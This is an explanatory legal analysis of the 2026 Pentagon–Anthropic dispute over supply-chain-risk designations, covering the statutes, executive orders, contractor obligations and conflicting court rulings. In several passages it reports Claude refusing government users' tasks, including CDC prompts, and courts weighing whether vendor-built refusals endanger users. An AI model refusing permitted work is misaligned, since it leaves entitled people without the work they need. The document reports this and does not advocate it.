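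None of this changed the agreement, as far as the public knows. The successful protest against Project Maven in 2018 drew thousands of signatures. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since made organizing harder by shutting down many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened workers generally. In 2024 Google fired more than two dozen employees after protests over an Israeli government contract.

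Protest had more effect at OpenAI, which added surveillance terms within days of signing. At least one senior employee had resigned, but OpenAI also faced a customer boycott and far more press attention. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said some colleagues had not even heard of the letter to Pichai. He did not expect the military to put Gemini on a drone soon, because such models are too large and slow, but he worried that the agreement would set a precedent for more capable models.

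### Did Anthropic's refusal help its rivals?

Anthropic's refusal probably strengthened OpenAI's position for a short time. On February 23, sources said OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close" to a deal, but that officials had gone back to the company "with a new sense of urgency". The Pentagon was about to lose its only model for classified work, and only xAI had signed on to supply a replacement. On February 27, OpenAI signed an agreement that, by its own account, gave it full control over its safeguards. The next week, after a public outcry that would have been much smaller if Anthropic had quietly signed, the Pentagon accepted limits on using purchased data about Americans.

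This advantage was limited. Officials were already insisting in February that OpenAI and Google accept the "all lawful purposes" clause, and both did. Given Hegseth's January order, the Pentagon would have demanded it whatever Anthropic did.

Google negotiated from a worse position two months later. The Pentagon had two other suppliers by then, and it had shown with Anthropic that a company that refused could lose far more than one contract. Nolan noted that Google could cite the legal and business risks of refusing. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but the reported wording suggests that Google got weaker ones, either because the Pentagon did not offer it those terms or because Google did not insist on them.

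It is hard to tell which, because Google may never have wanted strong restrictions. Walker's newsletter endorsed lawful use as a principle. If Google didn't ask for a restriction, its agreement is not evidence of whether it could have got one. The spread of agreements does show that later signers found the clause easier to defend, because they could describe it as a consensus.

The Pentagon may also have wanted the May agreements to put pressure on Anthropic. Warren quoted a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push the company to drop its objections. This is compatible with Michael's explanation, since having several suppliers makes a buyer both safer and better able to bargain. If OpenAI and Google had refused alongside Anthropic in February, the Pentagon would have had to rely on xAI alone or compromise, though it might also have threatened all three.

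By September the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic had by then lost most of the bargaining power it had as the only supplier for classified work, but it could still gain some from having a better model. Breaking Defense noted in May that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model despite the ban.

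## What is a supply-chain-risk designation, and how was it used against Anthropic?

A supply-chain-risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier because someone might use its products for sabotage or spying. Suppose a foreign intelligence service persuades a maker of network equipment to add a hidden function, and the Pentagon installs the equipment in a command center. The Pentagon would want to stop buying from that company immediately and keep other contractors from building its equipment into their own products. It might also want to hide its discovery from the company. Debarment, the usual way to ban a company from federal contracts, is too slow in such a case because the government must normally notify the company and let it respond first.

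### The two laws

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic. Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Congress added section 4713 in 2018, after concern about the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE.

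| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Any federal agency, for its own purchases |
| Definition of risk | That "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | That someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Consultation | With procurement officials. Pentagon rules add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. | A joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and chief information officers, with a risk assessment |
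| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To committees of Congress, with a discussion of the alternatives considered. The company need not hear in advance. | To the company, which has 30 days to respond. An agency can act first if an "urgent national security interest" requires it. |
| Systems covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, commanding forces or weapons | Nearly all information technology, including products that merely contain some |
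| Route of appeal | An ordinary lawsuit in a federal trial court | A petition to the D.C. Circuit |

A company has 60 days from the notice to file a petition under section 4713, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

The two definitions share many words, but section 4713 does not mention an adversary, and it uses "manipulate", which is broader than "subvert". This gave the Pentagon a better argument under section 4713, the newer law, since a company can openly restrict how its product works without being an adversary. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that argument in September 2026, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), while Judge Lin had held in August that section 3252 is about covert acts.

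Neither law lets the Pentagon exclude a company from other agencies' contracts or from private business. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) describes a separate procedure for wider bans under the 2018 law, in which a council of several agencies can recommend excluding a company or removing its products. Anthropic feared that its section 4713 designation would lead to such a ban, but it does not seem to have done so, since GSA expanded its agreement with the company in October.

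### Earlier uses

The few known uses of these powers involved foreign companies. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it knew of no earlier public designation under section 4713 and only one public use of any part of the 2018 law, against a Swiss company with Russian backing that the Kremlin had praised. In 2012, the Pentagon's instructions for the law that became section 3252 described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The Pentagon can limit what it discloses about a section 3252 designation, so it may have excluded other companies without the public knowing.

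This history makes Anthropic's designation unusual but does not show that it was unlawful. Neither definition is restricted to foreign suppliers, and an American company can also employ a saboteur.

### The president's order and Hegseth's post

On February 27, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social, his social network, telling agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but giving those "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. He wrote that if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out, he would make it comply, "with major civil and criminal consequences to follow".

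Hegseth posted on X at 5:14 p.m., according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). That was 14 minutes after his deadline for Anthropic. He ordered the designation and wrote that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

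Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* that neither man cited a law. The most obvious basis for Trump's order is the president's authority over executive agencies, which can usually choose their own software. Government lawyers later described the agencies' actions as "internal IT housekeeping". That would fairly describe an office switching chatbots, but Trump had ordered agencies, including those with no role in national security, never to do business with Anthropic again.

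Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had the widest reach of the measures and the weakest legal basis. Read literally, it would have made Amazon, which hosts Claude and owns a large share of Anthropic, choose between its military customers and Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the ban. Its lawyers argued that the court should not take the post announcing it literally, because Hegseth had no power to issue such an order.

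Hegseth had still not withdrawn the ban when Judge Lin ruled in August. At a hearing in March, a government lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against it and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban without going to court, by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

### The designations of March 3

The formal designations, which Hegseth signed on March 3, were much narrower than his post. Under section 3252, Anthropic could no longer supply national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the section 4713 designation applied only to Pentagon purchases, but it covered every Anthropic company and all their products that met the law's broad definition of technology. Neither designation stopped military contractors from using Claude in work for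 private customers.

Hegseth used the urgency exception to skip the 30 days that section 4713 normally gives a company to respond. His written explanation was one sentence stating that an urgent national security interest existed. The letters Anthropic received on March 4 did not give the facts behind the designations, and the company saw the supporting documents only after it sued.

The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3, and Anthropic filed a second petition in case the first no longer covered the decision, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

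### The order to remove Claude

The Pentagon's chief information officer then sent senior leaders a memorandum on removing Claude. The California court dates it March 5, and Anthropic dates it March 6. Military offices had 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks" and from the department's lists of approved technology. They also had to write the restriction into "all current and future contracts".

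The order relied on the two designations, but section 3252 alone could not have authorized all of it, because that section covers only national security systems. An office that used Claude to schedule meetings on an ordinary network, for example, would have had to remove it under section 4713.

The Pentagon also canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that these included its 2025 prototype agreement. But government lawyers in California argued during the summer that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, so the agreement's status at that point is unclear. Canceling it may not have cost Anthropic much directly, since public records last showed only $2 million committed under the agreement.

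### Michael's four pages

Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum on March 2, the first business day after Hegseth ordered it. Judge Lin found no documented concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in the company's earlier years of government work. The Pentagon also had a February 26 background report on Anthropic from an outside vendor, but Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

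Michael argued that Anthropic had the opportunity and the motive to interfere with military systems. He said it had the opportunity because AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation".

He cited Anthropic's conduct during the negotiations as evidence of motive: its insistence on terms stricter than the law, the approval role he said it had claimed, its statements to the press and its question about a military operation. In his view, each made the company more dangerous, and together they turned a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an "unacceptable national security threat".

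The Pentagon can reasonably consider motive, since few militaries would wait for proof that a supplier had sabotaged a weapon before they stopped trusting it. But Michael's evidence consisted of things Anthropic had said to the Pentagon, to a business partner or to the public, and the company disputes that it ever asked for an approval role. Michael also wrote that Anthropic's terms were an attempt to gain an "operational veto", and that this by itself "triggers the legal definition" of a supply-chain risk. That interpretation stretches section 3252, because the Pentagon can read a license term and refuse it, which it cannot do with a hidden function.

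Since any developer could secretly alter a model, the case against Anthropic in particular depends on the evidence of motive.

The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment for section 3252 to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it. He said in a court declaration that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after reorganizations in 2025. He probably knew more about Claude than an intelligence official would have, but he was also negotiating with the company he was assessing, and his memorandum treated its conduct in those talks as part of the risk.

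### Could the Pentagon have done less?

Hegseth made the required finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. However, the record does not show which measures the Pentagon considered, and he did not discuss any in his letters to Congress.

At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a Pentagon that distrusted Claude could simply stop doing business with the company. Sharon Swingle, for the government, replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and saw a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is a better argument than the one about a veto, because it is hard to plan around a supplier that might add restrictions later. But the Pentagon could have addressed that risk with a contract that fixed the terms for several years.

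In California, government lawyers added that ending Anthropic's own contracts would not have kept Claude out of other companies' products. This was a real problem, since most of the military's use of Claude went through partners such as Palantir. The Pentagon could have negotiated changes to those partners' contracts or started debarment proceedings. Judge Lin noted that contractors generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000. But that rule exempts off-the-shelf products, and a contractor might have argued that commercial Claude was one.

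These alternatives would have taken longer, so the Pentagon's case depends heavily on urgency. It is hard to see why the Pentagon could not wait 30 days for Anthropic's response when it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

Soon after the posts, an article on Lawfare, a national security law website, accepted that Claude raised "concerning vendor reliability issues" for the government but concluded that the designation went beyond what the statute allows.

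### The threat to compel Anthropic

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to prioritize national defense orders. To use it, the Pentagon would have declared Anthropic essential to national security.

Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by Friday, February 27, so nobody had to decide whether the act could force a company to give up a license term or retrain a model that refused certain requests.

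Like Amodei, Judge Lin saw a contradiction. She considered the threat to compel Anthropic inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. That threat can be partly reconciled with the threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, since the Pentagon could need Claude during the six-month transition and still want a different supplier afterward. If the Pentagon mainly worried about hidden changes in future versions, it could also sensibly keep using a version it had already tested.

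But using the act for longer would have increased the danger that Michael described. The Pentagon would have been installing new models from a company forced to supply them, and such a company would have more reason for sabotage than one that had only lost a contract. The two threats are easier to reconcile as ways to pressure Anthropic, since carrying out either would have harmed the company for refusing "all lawful uses".

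### The effects on Anthropic

Thirteen civilian agencies took steps to cut off Anthropic after Trump's post, according to the records before the California court. The same day, GSA suspended Claude on its shared AI service for agencies. Venable reported that GSA also removed the company from its main purchasing program. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. Officials at the State Department told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders.

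Judge Lin found that eight of the thirteen agencies had made final decisions, while the other five, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence of any action by some other agencies it had sued, such as the Social Security Administration.

The figures for the commercial damage come from Anthropic. The company said in sworn declarations that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Anthropic estimated that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers if all the measures took full effect. It estimated the total loss at "multiple billions of dollars"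 of its 2026 revenue.

The government did not rebut this estimate, but it cited reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave those reports little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the measures on March 26, after four weeks. The injunction also means that nobody can check Anthropic's forecast against what happened. A company asking for emergency relief has an incentive to choose a high estimate, and "50 to 100 percent" is a wide range. The customers' reactions are better evidence because they had already happened. In April, the D.C. Circuit nevertheless described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

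The section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. In May, Axios reported that Anthropic could not enter into new defense contracts.

### What contractors had to do

In the first days, military contractors did not know which law applied to them. Anthropic expected a designation under section 3252, while Venable thought the administration might be relying on the 2018 law. The administration ended up using both.

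Section 4713 applies to contractors through a standard clause in nearly all federal contracts, which prime contractors must pass on to every subcontractor. According to TechNet, a designation applies to anything a company uses "as part of the performance" of a covered contract. Contractors therefore had to find out where their own staff and suppliers used Claude, decide which uses were part of Pentagon work, and replace Claude in those uses.

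The government gave inconsistent explanations of which uses of Anthropic's products the designation covered. In the California case, its lawyers said the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. Under that interpretation, a contractor with a general license could use Claude to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But in the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon wrote that contractors could not use Anthropic's products while working on Pentagon contracts.

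Suppose a software company with Pentagon contracts uses Claude in four ways. The rules would depend on which measure it looked at:

| Use of Claude | Hegseth's post | Section 3252, as government lawyers explained it | Section 4713, as the Pentagon explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software for a private hospital | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writing software for the FDA | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
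| Writing software for an Army command system | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Running inside that Army system, with Anthropic as a subcontractor | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Trump's order to all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology also put the FDA work in doubt. The March injunction suspended that order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation, leaving only the section 4713 designation in effect.

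Even then, companies did not know what to do about software that Claude had already helped to write. Such software does not contain Claude, but a contractor might have used Claude to perform the contract. A brief from TechNet and other trade associations complained that there was "no clear guidance" on this. It also reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, but gave no numbers in the opening pages, where it makes this claim.

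Many companies had good reason to go further than the law required, because a contractor that misjudged its requirements could lose its Pentagon business, while one that gave up Claude only had to pay to switch to another model. After the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation in September, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

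## What have the courts decided?

Two courts have issued final rulings on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, with opposite results. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation under section 3252, the Pentagon's own supply-chain law. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713, a broader 2018 law. The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Anthropic can sell to the rest of the government and to private companies.

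### Why there are two cases

Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit to review action taken under section 4713, as that court's opinion explains. Anthropic therefore had to challenge its section 4713 designation there and its section 3252 designation in an ordinary trial court.

The California case was also broader. Lin reviewed the section 3252 designation, President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Claude, and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only what the Pentagon did under section 4713. It therefore fell mainly to Lin to judge the government's most extreme measures and angriest language.

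### The March injunction

On March 26, Lin granted a preliminary injunction suspending all three measures. A judge can issue this kind of temporary order before a final ruling if the party suing is likely to win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes Lin as finding no support in the statute for the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way.

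The injunction restored the situation that existed before Trump's and Hegseth's posts of February 27. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still switch to other suppliers by any lawful means.

The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on April 2, but did not ask it to suspend the injunction during the appeal. Lin later counted this against the government, because it had obeyed the injunction for five months without pointing to any harm. But the Pentagon had less reason to seek a suspension because the section 4713 designation still kept Claude out of its contracts.

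### The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay

Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, a similar form of temporary relief. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasted their four-page decision with the 43 pages Lin wrote in March.

The judges did not decide whether the designation was legal. In their April order, they called the questions "novel and difficult" and said they had found little guidance in earlier rulings. They compared the harm each side would suffer while the case continued.

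The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But they treated its constitutional complaints as mainly financial too, because Anthropic had not shown that the designation had silenced it during the lawsuit. They also saw signs that the dispute had helped its business. Amodei had told his staff that the public and the media "see us as the heroes" and that Claude was second in the App Store.

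On the other side, the judges gave great weight to an ongoing military conflict. They thought a stay would force the military to prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services". This probably overstated the burden, since Lin's injunction had suspended the other designation without requiring the Pentagon to use Claude. Their point about contractors was stronger, because without a designation the Pentagon might have had to remove Claude from contractors' work one contract at a time.

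The order favored the government, but only on what should happen while the case is pending. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called it a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to MeriTalk. The judges also found that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges", and agreed to hear the case quickly.

The judges heard arguments on May 19. Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, Bloomberg Government reported. The court asked for more written arguments two days later, and again after the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June. By then, outsiders had filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon. The briefs for Anthropic came from groups that included former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google.

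### Judge Lin's final ruling

Lin held a hearing on July 30. By then, according to Lawfare, both sides agreed that she could decide the case on the written record. She did so by summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the important facts aren't reasonably in dispute.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. In her August order, Lin held that Congress was aiming at covert acts and hacks. She cited the concern in a 2010 Senate report that suppliers might introduce "counterfeit or malicious code". Anthropic had instead stated openly what it would not allow.

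Government lawyers argued that the company might still turn to sabotage, citing its hostile public statements and an executive's question about the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin did not see how open disagreement implied secret sabotage. She pointed out that many defense software suppliers could hide something in an update. If the Pentagon could call any such supplier an adversary for being stubborn or asking awkward questions, the definition of an adversary would no longer limit anything.

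The government asked the court to defer heavily to the Pentagon, arguing that predicting threats is the Pentagon's job. Lin replied that even with "maximum deference" she found no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage.

Lin also concluded that the Pentagon's stated reasons were a pretext. Hegseth announced his decision on a Friday, and Emil Michael finished the memorandum justifying it the following Monday. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed officials to reconsider a policy even though they already preferred one outcome, but those officials had taken six weeks to do so. Lin also counted it against the Pentagon that its explanation had changed during the lawsuit.

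The government asked Judge Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction but leave it in force. Courts sometimes do this when an agency has only skipped a procedure. Lin refused because the Pentagon had also misapplied the law itself. She set the designation aside, held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction, and refused to delay the injunction by seven days.

The ruling does not entitle Anthropic to military contracts. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she did not stop agencies from ending their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

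Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who wrote the only brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, criticized the decision the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer describes the Pentagon's problem fairly, and that uncertainty would justify buying from someone else, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was an adversary, as section 3252 requires.

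### The claims Anthropic lost

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had no authority under any statute or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic had cited four procurement laws only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent a president who exceeds a statute has not necessarily violated the Constitution. She held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked the constitutional power to give such an order.

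This loss had limited effect because Lin also found that the order was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Trump was not a defendant, so her relief applies to the agencies that would carry out his order, not to Trump himself.

Anthropic also relied on a law that forbids agencies to impose penalties without legal authority. It won this claim against the Pentagon and the eight civilian agencies that had made final decisions. It lost the claim against five agencies that had taken only interim steps, but won its free speech and due process claims against them. Anthropic conceded that four other bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board and the National Endowment for the Arts, had not acted against it, and it lost every claim against them.

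Lin did not rule on some of Anthropic's other legal theories. One was that the government had discriminated against the company's viewpoint, which is a separate free speech claim from retaliation.

### The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation

Judge Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September 25 opinion, which Judge Rao joined. They interpreted section 4713 almost word by word. The section covers sabotage and also the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design so as to "deny" its function.

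"Any person" includes an American company with no hostile intent. The majority then asked whether Anthropic manipulates the design of Claude to deny some of its functions. Katsas relied on Anthropic's own description of its product to answer this. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, the company has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of principles on matters such as privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality".

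Anthropic decides what Claude will refuse to do and builds the refusals into the model. Katsas added that this was a real concern because such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The CDC, whose prompts Claude refused in 2025, was probably one of those users.

The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic even though the majority said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". This is the core of the Pentagon's case, and it has practical force. If a model refuses to analyze the path of an incoming missile, the crew is in the same danger whether a saboteur or a conscientious engineer trained it to refuse.

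Anthropic had answered that it has no "kill switch" and cannot access a model after delivery. Without needing to reject this evidence, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", meaning systems that are never replaced with newer versions.

The majority also considered the executive's question about a military operation, which Katsas described as a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use. He wrote that the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work "as needed and intended". The majority concluded that the Secretary was responsible for weighing such risks in a new technology and had not exceeded his powers.

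This argument has a gap because the restrictions Katsas described as built into Claude, such as the refusal to help make biological weapons, were not the ones in dispute. The Pentagon designated Anthropic after the company refused to give up two contractual restrictions, and the record before Lin showed that it had no technical means of enforcing them. The majority could reasonably infer that a company willing to train some refusals into its model might add others, but this was a prediction about future versions of Claude.

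The majority's interpretation also covers many other companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, because they too decide what their models will refuse to do. The Pentagon would still have to make the other findings that the statute requires, but if courts readily accept those findings, a company's protection depends mainly on the Secretary's restraint.

CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, called the decision "troubling" and complained of the uncertainty for contractors.

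### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate". She argued that, read alongside nearby terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it refers to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her view that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

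She therefore concluded that Anthropic fell outside the definition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary reverses her conclusion, describing her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" it.

Henderson was also concerned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". This concern is hard to dismiss, because a supplier that saw what happened to Anthropic would think carefully before refusing a term, even if it had good technical reasons.

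Each side has an argument from the text. Congress wrote "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", which suggests that it did not mean to require malice for manipulation. But if "manipulate" covers every choice a developer makes about its own product, it is hard to see why Congress listed sabotage separately.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's own words describe different threats from the one the judges found. Henderson's interpretation seems closer to the foreign threats Congress had in mind in 2018, while the majority's is closer to the literal wording, and judges often disagree about whether intent or wording should matter more.

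### How far the rulings conflict

The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. The two rulings can both be right on that question, but they are much harder to reconcile on issues that do not depend on the statutory definitions.

| Issue | Lin, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on section 4713 | Do they conflict? |
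|---|---|---|---|
| What is a supply-chain risk? | Covert sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person" that denies a product's functions | No. The statutes use different words. |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No | No, for the same reason |
| Did the Pentagon deal properly with less intrusive measures? | No. It gave no sign of having considered any. | Yes. Hegseth could choose a "clean break". | Largely. Both laws require the same finding. |
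| Was notice after the decision enough? | No | Yes | Yes, on what due process requires |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No. They excluded it for refusing a contract term. | Yes, on why the Pentagon acted |

The two courts drew such different lessons from the CDC incident because they differed over motive. Lin was applying a law about adversaries, so it mattered that the refusals did not seem malicious. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, all that mattered was that Claude had refused.

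### Less intrusive measures

Lin dismissed Hegseth's finding on this point as "boilerplate". The record contained no discussion of alternatives, so she inferred that he had repeated the statutory phrase without doing the underlying analysis.

The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted the more general reason that, once Hegseth had identified a risk, he could avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor. This is a sensible reason for a broad exclusion, because a contractor may use Claude in dozens of places, and the Pentagon would otherwise have to study each one to decide which were dangerous.

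Lin criticized the Pentagon for not recording this reasoning at the time. The D.C. Circuit also reviewed the Pentagon's June decision to keep the designation, which may have given more explanation than the March papers. Even so, Lin required much more explanation than the D.C. Circuit did for essentially the same finding.

### Notice and the right to respond

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive anyone of liberty or property without "due process of law". The government must usually tell people about an action against them and let them respond before it takes effect. In an emergency, it can sometimes act first, for example by freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it.

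Lin relied on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier, on August 18, in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*. That case concerned the Pentagon's decision to put a company on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that the Pentagon must show such a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it, unless there is a specific need for urgency. Lin applied the same rule to Anthropic.

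She saw no emergency, since the Pentagon controlled when it would install any new version of Claude. She also thought an earlier reply from Anthropic might have made a difference, because the company could easily have corrected the errors in Michael's memorandum about its access to models it had delivered.

The D.C. Circuit's majority decided that the need to move quickly justified giving notice afterward. The Pentagon emailed Anthropic on March 4 and sent its supporting materials on March 19. Anthropic responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to change his mind.

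Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had misused section 4713's exception for urgent cases. The majority held that any mistake was harmless, because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" to the designation and could not show that an earlier challenge would have helped.

Lin had rejected a similar argument in her case, reasoning that a court could not assume Hegseth would have ignored better information if he had received it first. Her reasoning is more persuasive on this point. By June, Hegseth had told the public that his decision was "final" and had defended it in two courts. His refusal to reverse it then is weak evidence of what he would have done in February if he had had Anthropic's reply.

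### Free speech

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety. They disagreed about whether that speech caused the designation.

Lin applied a three-part test, under which Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not contest the second part. On the third, Lin relied partly on timing. The record contained no discussion of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement of February 26. She also relied on Michael's memorandum, in which he listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one of the reasons the risk had risen.

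The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. It said it would have, but Lin was not convinced, because Anthropic had kept the same restrictions for two years while the Pentagon gave it a high security clearance. She also noted that Michael was still trying to reach a deal after the designation. To Lin, this suggested that the government could accept Anthropic's contract position but wanted to punish its public criticism.

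The D.C. Circuit's majority reached the opposite conclusion. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The majority contrasted this refusal with the company's speech, which it described as support for more regulation of AI. Lin's description of that speech also included Anthropic's public criticism of the terms the Pentagon wanted.

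There is evidence for both readings. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon, which Lin interpreted as a complaint about publicity. But in his next words, Trump accused the company of trying to force the military to "obey their Terms of Service", which sounds more like a complaint about the contract. Michael's remark about the press is harder for the government to explain away, because it appears in the document meant to justify the designation.

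Officials were most plausibly angry about both. If so, the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove what. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted anyway, while the majority saw no causal link to begin with.

The two courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. The government has more freedom to react to speech when it chooses contractors than when it regulates the public, and its lawyers asked Lin to apply the more lenient standard for contractors. She declined because Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond choosing a contractor, and added that Anthropic would win under the lenient standard too.

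A court could therefore hold, without contradicting itself, that the public orders were retaliation and that a narrower exclusion from Pentagon contracts was not. But Lin held that the section 3252 designation was also retaliation, and Hegseth signed it on the same day as the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld. This may be the part of her ruling most vulnerable on appeal. She found the evidence of motive so one-sided that no trial was necessary, but a month later two appellate judges looked at many of the same events and saw no retaliation.

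### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. Federal appeals courts normally decide cases in panels of three, but all of a court's active judges can rehear an important case "en banc".

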